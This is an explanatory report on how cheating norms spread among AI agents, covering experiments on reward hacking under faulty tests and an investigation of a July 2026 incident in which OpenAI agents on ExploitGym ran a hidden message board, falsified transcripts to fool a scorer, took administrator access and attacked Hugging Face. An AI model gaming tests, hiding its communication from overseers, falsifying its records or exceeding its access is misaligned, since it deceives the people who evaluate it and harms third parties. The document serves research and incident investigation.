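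Data from social networks built for AI agents can be hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed posts by 32,000 agents on one such network, Chirper.ai. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as chance would predict, which is selection. The similarity between connected agents was also about six times as high after a year of connection, which Hashemi and Macy consider consistent with influence. This increase could also have occurred if connections between dissimilar agents ended sooner, or if connected agents responded to the same trending topics.

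Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found evidence for selection in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, a study of 42 forums on Moltbook, another platform for agents. Posts in many specialised forums became more alike over 18 weeks, but agents active for at least ten of those weeks did not grow more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they had joined (average similarity 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other forum), and agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer. A community can therefore develop its own style without any member changing how it writes. Li and colleagues couldn't see the agents' system prompts, which may have determined both where they posted and how they wrote.

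A third study, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), used regressions to separate selection from influence. It reports that agents first connected with others whose writing had a similar gender style, and later modestly influenced one another. Both processes may occur in such networks, in proportions that vary with the behaviour and the platform.

Shared weights, prompts and tasks make it harder to tell whether a norm was copied or arose separately. An idea that is rare among people may occur to hundreds of copies of one model, so its rarity is weaker evidence of copying than it would be if two friends had the same unusual habit. *Mind Viruses* reports that themes such as consciousness and resonance kept recurring in several self-spreading ideas evolved for the study, largely regardless of what each idea was about. Copies that start the same task together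 will also reach the same decision at slightly different times, so one will appear to have led the others.

An auditor can usually adjust for a recorded trait, but only by comparing agents that have it with agents that don't. If every agent has the same model and prompt, the auditor can't make that comparison for either one.

### Assigning exposure at random

An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing at random which agents see a message. On average, the two groups will have similar tasks, prompts and inclinations, including any that nobody recorded. If their behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the message. This conclusion applies to the agents and tasks in the experiment, and doesn't by itself show how a norm spread in an earlier incident.

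Ozer and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,260 agents and seven models. Three agents in each team worked on separate tasks that no honest solution could pass, because one of five tests contradicted the instructions. A fourth, scripted teammate either said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or said nothing. After the first message, 66.2% of agents cheated, compared with 55.7% after the second and 62.9% after silence.

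These averages combine models that behaved very differently. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did, so the messages could have little effect on their behavior. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated in 78.3% of cases when the teammate was silent, 98.3% after it admitted cheating and 45.0% after it reported the problem honestly.

The idea that cheating was normal spread more clearly than cheating itself. When the teammate admitted cheating, 21 of 60 DeepSeek agents both cheated and described it as normal, compared with 1 of 60 when the teammate was silent. Agents often called cheating a rule of their group, such as "the team norm", although only one scripted teammate had mentioned it.

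### Cheating with nobody to copy

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how cheating starts and spreads among agents. It reports 17 experiments, each with a design fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The first 14 experiments all used gpt-5.6-luna.

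When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round the record was empty, so agents had no cheat to copy, yet 133 of 408 (33%) cheated.

Vaid traced this to a single line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 single agents given this line, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such line. The norm thus arose separately in many agents because their shared prompt contained this line. At a rate of 33%, a team of 16 would have about five first-round cheaters, so an auditor would be wrong to look for a single agent that started the cheating.

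### What a teammate's accepted cheat added

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Taken alone, this comparison may exaggerate the effect of exposure. In teams of live agents, the record contains only honest work if nobody cheated in the previous round, which is more likely when the problem offers little temptation. Agents working on that problem in the next round would also be less likely to cheat, regardless of what they had seen.

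Other experiments avoided this weakness by planting the cheat. In one, Vaid put zero, one, two or three accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. A single cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's rate of cheating from 44% to 96%, gpt-4.1's from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Vaid pooled ten comparisons on several models and estimated that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% interval 72 to 197).

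Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Ozer and colleagues also never saw it cheat, and it reported the cheating teammate to the user in more than 90% of cases. A norm that spreads easily among copies of one model may therefore not spread to an agent running a different model.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated after seeing a cheat wrote its own code. An auditor who searched submissions for copied lines would have found no connection between the agents.

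### Whether the teammate or the label persuaded the agents

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a method and a sign that the method is allowed. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. When Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated with the full record, 74 without the labels, and 68 without the sentence explaining how acceptance worked. The label clearly affected the cheating rate, but most agents cheated without it.

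Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Some of them might have cheated anyway, so the 34% may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. In other experiments, the share of agents that cheated without seeing one ranged from 0% to 44%, depending largely on whether they had read the acceptance sentence.

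Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% cheated if it was labelled "accepted". In a different experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two.

These results complicate any claim that A influenced B. A wrote the cheat, but the automatic check generated the label, and the operator wrote the sentence explaining the label. Removing any of the three could have changed B's decision.

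Vaid used a probe to look for a sense of permission in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was trained to detect a statement that cheating on the tests was allowed. On a scale where 0 is the average for agents working alone and 1 is the average for agents given that statement, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.61). Those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. As with the collusion probes, a raised score may also reflect what the agent had read rather than what it had concluded. The label experiments are better evidence because they measured what agents did.

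### The share of cheats that exposure caused

Suppose a gpt-5.6-luna agent saw one accepted cheat and then cheated. It may have cheated because of what it saw, but 44% of agents cheated without seeing anything of the kind. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, analyse the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an effect would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. If $x$ is exposure and $y$ is cheating, it is

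$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

where $y'_{x'}$ means that the agent would not have cheated without the exposure. Nobody can observe this directly, because the same decision can't happen both with and without exposure. But a randomised experiment limits the possible values. If $p_1$ is the rate of cheating with exposure and $p_0$ the lower rate without it, then

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

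In a group of 100 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96 would cheat after exposure and 44 would cheat without it. At least 52 of the 96 would therefore cheat because of the exposure, or 54%. The exposure can't cause more than 56 of the 96 cheats, or 58%, because only 56 agents would have stayed honest without it.

The gap between the two figures comes from the four agents that stayed honest after exposure. Perhaps nothing would have made them cheat, or perhaps they would have cheated if the example hadn't deterred them. If exposure never deters an agent, the answer is exactly 54%.

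That assumption isn't safe for language models. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a dissenting answer and explanation from another model. Many switched to that answer, but in about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the model became more committed to its original one.

The table applies the bounds to the experiments by Vaid and by Ozer and colleagues.

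| Model | Experiment | Cheated without exposure | Cheated after exposure | Exposed cheaters that cheated because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Vaid | 9% | 86% | 90–100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | Vaid | 17% | 58% | 71–100% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Vaid | 44% | 96% | 54–58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ozer and colleagues | 78% | 98% | 20–22% |

The two models that cheated most often after exposure have the lowest shares of cheating caused by it, because many of their agents would have cheated anyway. An auditor who saw only that 98% of DeepSeek agents had cheated after a teammate's announcement could wrongly attribute nearly all of that cheating to the announcement. The DeepSeek agents mostly copied the justification for cheating rather than the cheating itself. Of the 21 that cheated and called it normal, the lower bound implies that about 95% did so because of the teammate's message.

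Chance also matters because the experiments were small. With 78 agents in each condition, the share for gpt-5.6-luna could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

Courts have used a similar calculation in cases about harmful exposures. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required that the exposure at least double the risk, which makes the probability of necessity at least 50% if nothing else explains the difference. By that standard, a gpt-5.6-luna agent's cheating was slightly more likely than not the result of seeing the accepted cheat.

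### From a share to particular agents

According to the calculation, between 52 and 56 of the 96 cheating agents cheated because of exposure, but the two rates don't show which ones.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring other characteristics of each case can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of the gpt-5.6-luna agents had worked on a problem where nobody cheated without exposure and 92% did after it, while the other half had a problem where those rates were 88% and 100%. The averages are still 44% and 96%. But on the first problem, every exposed cheater cheated because of the exposure, so an auditor can be sure about each of them. On the second, only 12% of exposed cheaters did. The overall share is now a single value, about 54%, instead of a range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing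 part of the causal structure can also tighten the bounds.

In a real incident, agents choose what to read, so the simple formula doesn't apply. Tian and Pearl give bounds that combine data from a log with data from an experiment. Suppose that among 100 agents, 60 read A's note and 48 of those skip the check, while 12 of the 40 non-readers skip it. If the readers had otherwise been like the non-readers, 30% of them, or 18, would have skipped the check anyway. The note would then have caused 30 of the readers' 48 skips, or 63%.

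Now suppose the operator reruns all 100 agents without the note, and 40 skip the check. If the note had no indirect effect on the non-readers, they still account for about 12 of these skips. The other 28 must come from the readers, who were therefore more inclined to skip the check from the start. The note caused at least 20 of the readers' 48 original skips, or 42%. It caused at most 32, or 67%, because only 32 of the 60 readers would have run the check without it. The operator needs the rerun to detect the error and the log to identify which agents chose to read the note.

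### How long the norm lasted

Vaid also tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would cheat again on a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The accepted cheat was still in the agents' context, which may be the only reason the norm lasted.

In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could have been chance. Notes could still carry a norm, for example if an agent wrote one that openly recommended cheating. But if a new agent cheats after reading ordinary notes from an earlier cheater, that is weak evidence that it got the habit from the notes, since about a third of agents would have cheated anyway.

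### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to follow a cheat through a larger population. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

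Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid had assigned the neighbours, so agents choosing similar company can't explain this. But nobody assigned who would cheat, apart from the planted agents, and a common cause could produce a similar pattern.

For example, suppose half the networks had a tempting problem on which 40% of agents cheated independently, and the other half had one on which 1% did. About 95% of agents with the tempting problem would have at least one cheater among their six neighbours, compared with 6% of agents with the other problem. Across all the networks, about 38% of agents with a cheating neighbour would cheat, compared with 3% of the rest, even though no agent had influenced another.

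The experiments with planted cheats make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference. But Vaid found one common cause in the networks. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so Vaid ran a separate experiment in which agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, while no agents with an empty record did so in teams of the same size. Agents surrounded by failed honest attempts can therefore start cheating without seeing anyone else do it. It would be fairer to compare the planted cheater's six neighbours with agents elsewhere in the network in the round just after the cheat.

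When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The norm may have died out, or the second problem may have offered less temptation.

### One exposure or several

Theories of how behaviour spreads distinguish simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough, from complex contagion, which requires reinforcement from several others. The distinction matters for an audit because adoption after one exposure could have a single source. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues modelled norms in human populations without assuming either kind. One exposure was enough when the new norm required little sacrifice and people were not very conformist, but several were necessary when it required a large sacrifice and conformism was strong. They argue that it is rarely possible to tell from adoption records alone which kind is at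 work, partly because network structure can make one look like the other.

One exposure produced most of the effect on cheating in Vaid's faulty tests. Increasing the number of accepted cheats from one to three raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate only from 86% to 94%. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found more varied results in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They gave agents 3, 5 or 10 pieces of code from a teammate whose training had led it to cheat, and counted how often the agents cheated in the same way on other tasks.

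| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

More examples made a large difference to the first two models and little to the others.

Content also matters. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small models that some of their ten peers had accepted a weather forecast. The probability that an agent also accepted it followed an S-shaped curve, staying low until enough peers had accepted it and then rising steeply. For a plausible forecast, the probability of acceptance reached 50% with about three expert peers, but with unreliable peers it took more than nine. Agents with a credulous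 persona needed only one peer, and agents with a sceptical persona never accepted the forecast.

The number of contacts an agent has also changes its response. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a model whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared. The probability of sharing was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. When one of three contacts had shared it, the probability was 0.82 for a post about gun rights and at most 0.23 for three other posts. The number of exposures it takes to influence a model therefore depends on the message and the setting.

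Repeated exposure can also come from a single agent. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) showed groups of 12 agents one persuasive post per round, either always from the same account or from four accounts in turn. On a seven-point scale, the agents' average stance moved 0.06 points further towards the posts' position with four accounts than with one in one set of models, and 0.04 points less in a set of larger models. Both differences could have been due to chance. The number of accounts that promoted a norm may therefore be a poor measure of how much influence they had.

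### Why there may be no single source

If an agent adopts a norm only after seeing it three times, and it saw exactly three posts expressing it, then each post was necessary. The probability of necessity is 100% for all three authors, so an auditor who named only one would be right but would leave out two others who were equally necessary. If one exposure is enough, the three posts are redundant causes and none was necessary on its own.

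Vaid's results for gpt-4.1 are close to the second case. At least 90% of the agents that cheated after seeing three accepted cheats did so because of the three together, since 9% of agents cheated without seeing any. But if the cheating rate after two cheats lies between the rates after one and three, removing one of the three would lower the cheating rate by at most 8 percentage points. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the bounds to causes with more than two levels, which would let an auditor compare zero, one and three exposures in a single analysis. That analysis would still cover only the number of cheats an agent saw and would not identify whose cheat persuaded it.

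A norm can also change as it passes from agent to agent. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only code from the one before it, so the original cheater could influence later agents only through the agents in between. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often further along some of these chains, and the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. An auditor who traced the cheat to the first agent would have found its origin, but later agents wrote the justifications that were added as cheating became more common.

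Measuring how agents respond to exposure can help predict how far a norm will spread. Baumann and Starnini used such measurements to predict the size of cascades in networks of 1,000 agents, and the predictions closely matched full simulations. But many sequences of sharing can produce a cascade of the same size. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, nearly all agents sometimes adopted a belief, while in other runs with identical starting conditions most did not.

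Those simulations also illustrate how a late intervention could mislead an auditor. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that always held the belief and, once the rest of the population had adopted it, gradually removed this pressure. The belief persisted even after the pressure was gone. An auditor who began a rerun at that point and silenced the agents that had started the norm would see no change, even though the norm might never have taken hold without them.

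## What investigators could reconstruct from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In Vaid's networks, the experimenter chose whose code each agent saw and planted the first cheat. Investigators of a real incident must rely on whatever records survive. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a test of how much they can reconstruct from such records.

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could use a shared store of software packages as a message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted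 information about how ExploitGym would score them.

### How the investigators worked

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By matching the board to the transcripts, they could usually tell which agent had written a message and find agents that had read it. The volunteers who studied the German wiki had only its posts and no transcripts.

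Matching also helped identify the agent behind each name. Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. But the investigators could use the transcripts to trace nearly any message to its author, and they found that usually only one agent used a given name.

The first transcripts OpenAI provided, about 285 that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, would have been a poor basis for reconstructing the incident. To see what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents in the set, though a more careful search by OpenAI found six. A larger check by OpenAI then suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

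For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board during the incident and found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, attributed another six to agents in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the remaining one to an author. Given the sample size, agents outside the set could still have written up to about 5% of messages.

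The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They found points where an agent had learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the known times tended to cluster, and estimates far from any of them could be off by hours. Investigators can therefore establish that a practice appeared one afternoon and spread the next morning, but they may not be able to tell which of two agents acted first if the agents acted within minutes of each other.

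Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human, and the investigators then checked some of the results themselves.

### What they could trace

The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder apparently didn't realise that it had inspired them, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. An auditor who relied on the founder's account would have concluded that each agent had started messaging independently.

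About five hours before the founder started this board, other agents had been exchanging messages in a different part of the package store, and the founder didn't know about them. Agents had also used the store as a message board in May and June, before OpenAI rebuilt it and erased their messages.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the habit to training. The company teaches its models to work together through an official tool, and it found rare cases where agents without the tool improvised other channels. Training then reinforced this behaviour in several models, including the one that ran about 95% of the agents in the incident. This common cause would explain why two boards appeared independently within hours of each other.

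Agents wrote their messages on the board as folder names, and began almost all of them with "zz". The tool they used listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the founder may have got the idea from a folder called "zzhacked", which it saw when it first looked through the store. They can't be sure, because the founder could have worked out the advantage even if it hadn't seen that folder.

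Personal mailboxes have the clearest history of any of the agents' norms. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages and announced it on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the board too cluttered and created its own mailbox. In its reasoning, it called the mailbox a new convention, so it had probably not seen the first one. Another agent working on the same task began using this second mailbox and later created its own.

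The first clear case of copying came several hours later. An agent opened a third agent's mailbox about seven minutes after it was created, reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention", and set up its own mailbox. By the end of July 13, the investigators' search had labelled 19,504 messages as using mailboxes.

If investigators had only had the log of posts, all the mailboxes would have seemed to derive from the first one. The agents' reasoning suggested that mailboxes were invented twice, separately, and then copied. This conclusion depends on agents writing down where they got an idea, since an agent that copied a mailbox without saying so would have looked much like one that had invented it.

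### A shared mistake and a busy coordinator

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes for their tasks. OpenAI had not implemented a check on how the codes were obtained, but the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool the scorer when they could have submitted the codes, received full marks and stopped.

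The agents could have made this mistake without copying one another. Some had read the benchmark's published paper, which described the check. Others could have learned about the check from the board, where the founder told another agent that the scorer was strict. Because an agent might have got the belief from the paper, a post or both, deleting any one post might have changed little.

That other agent had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and became one of the board's main coordinators. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that originated with it, which is consistent with a share of about 15% to 49% of all agents.

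An agent can receive an assignment without acting on it. To get closer to measuring positive listening, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol rate messages from 1 to 5 according to how much each had changed what its reader did. Each rating was a judgement about a counterfactual that no one tested. The model also counted a message as read only if the agent had visibly responded to it. The method was therefore poorly suited to finding hidden influence, because the data would have missed an agent that read a post and changed its mind without visibly responding.

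How the attack began is also uncertain. On July 9, the founder asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. About a day later, another agent found some and posted them. The investigators think this agent was following an assignment from a third agent, but they had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added this episode and couldn't check.

### What the records left out

The transcripts covered just over 90% of activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. Most had small gaps, often because an agent's computer had reset, and some ended early. Agents also exchanged some messages in other parts of the package store and on outside services. The investigators think these were a small minority, but one message is enough to pass an idea between agents, so even a small gap could hide where an idea started.

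Agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. All the false entries found were small, obvious tests. The investigators' search missed some cases, including one by the founder, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Agents don't seem to have falsified their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it.

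The copy of the board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the package store, so the agents could have changed or deleted old messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to do this earlier in the month.

The AI analysts made their own errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described how an agent had disguised a malicious change with an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

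This is a particular problem for an audit of influence, because an analyst that readily accepts an agent's account of its motives will also accept its account of who persuaded it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

### Peer influence or selection

On the morning of July 11, one agent found a first way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it on the board. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

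Some agents cited their peers as a reason to take part. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

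Anderson thinks the behaviour did spread between agents, but that the strength of the effect is unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The messages may have had more effect on such agents because the messages justified what they were already doing. This could also explain why there is no evidence that any of them tried to report the others.

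OpenAI's data support the first part of this argument. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up roughly 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to use the board. The board's users were therefore far from a random sample of OpenAI's agents, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what an ordinary agent would have done after reading the same messages.

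Selection is a better explanation for which agents found the board than for what happened on July 11. The 533 agents had already been on the board for hours, most of them working on other ways to cheat, so a long-standing inclination to cheat can't by itself explain why their behavior suddenly changed.

The agents' opportunities also changed that morning. An agent that was already seeking Hugging Face's data might have attacked as soon as it received a message describing a way in, whatever the others were doing. The message would still have influenced it, but by providing information rather than by making the attack seem acceptable.

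The reasons agents gave fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many received several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
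| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

No one checked these labels in detail, and stated reasons can be unreliable evidence of influence, as in the Taiwanese recall experiment. The table is therefore weak evidence against peer influence, though it suggests that few agents thought they were following the others.

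Some agents also did things for the group that had little benefit for themselves. The board's projects sometimes needed a volunteer to run an experiment that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task. One agent with a large remaining budget worried that this was a bad trade, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. An inclination to cheat for a better score wouldn't explain why the agent gave up its chance of one.

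However, that agent already believed the scorer would reject its work, so it may have thought it had little to lose. Training could also have made agents generally willing to accept each other's requests. The request would still have helped cause what the agent did, but an agent without that training might have ignored it.

Agents also talked one another out of some actions. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the idea, citing the objection. Because the agent asked before deciding and then cited the reply, this is about as strong as transcript evidence of influence can be. It still doesn't show what the agent would have done if no one had replied.

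OpenAI also found agents that read about the attack, judged it unethical and declined to take part, which suggests that the messages didn't persuade every agent. The number of agents that declined matters for the selection argument, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators reported it.

### The rerun that would separate them

An investigator could test the two readings by restoring agents to the moment before they first opened the board. Some would find the board as it was on July 11. Others would find the same technical information without any sign that other agents were using it. A third group would find no board. The investigator would have to simulate Hugging Face, and would count attempts to attack it rather than successes, since agents without the board would lack the information needed to succeed.

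Suppose 90% of agents tried to attack after reading the full board, 60% after reading only the technical information, and 10% with no board. The technical information would account for 50 percentage points of the increase, and the signs that peers were involved would account for another 30. If selection explained everything, the three rates would be about the same. An investigator would need about 32 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 60%, but the test could still take a long time because some of the original agents ran for days.

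All of these agents would have found the board in the original incident, so the test wouldn't show how the board affects agents that weren't looking for a way to cheat. To test that, the investigator could show the same three versions to agents chosen at random, including some with solvable tasks. If these agents rarely attacked even after reading the full board, the messages would have worked mainly on agents that were already inclined to cheat, as Anderson suggests. If they attacked about as often as the original agents, the original agents' inclination to cheat would have mattered little.

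Investigators rerunning the agents would have to keep the software and instructions around them the same. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. An investigator who reran the agents in that setup might see almost no attacks with any version of the board and wrongly conclude that the messages had been harmless.

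The investigators couldn't run this experiment or take new readings of the main model's activations, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a rerun with that model might have been possible, but it was behind only about 5% of the agents. A rerun would also have required faithful copies of each agent's computer and of the board at the right moment.

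A comparison without reruns would have been weaker but still useful. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators' larger set of transcripts included only those that had used the board. With transcripts from the others, the investigators could have measured how often agents with the same impossible tasks tried to break into outside companies on their own.

Resets also accidentally produced something like a rerun. When an agent's computer reset, the agent lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending. An investigator could compare what an agent did before and after a reset, although the board would have changed in the meantime. OpenAI redacted many details of the resets from the published report, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

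### Access for the next investigation

METR had asked for broader access in July 2026, before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that independent researchers be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. The researchers would get complete transcripts or the original environments, and they could interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

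The first of these would allow the rerun described above. Retraining would address whether the July agents would have set up a message board at all if training had not rewarded improvised messaging. No rerun of those agents could answer that question.

At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model or examine how training had produced its behaviour. OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the boards that agents had used in May. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

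Later agreements have gone further in some respects. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a configuration error. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms, which in many cases let OpenAI choose which staff the assessors speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Under that proposal, METR would have had access to code and infrastructure close to that of an employee studying the same questions.
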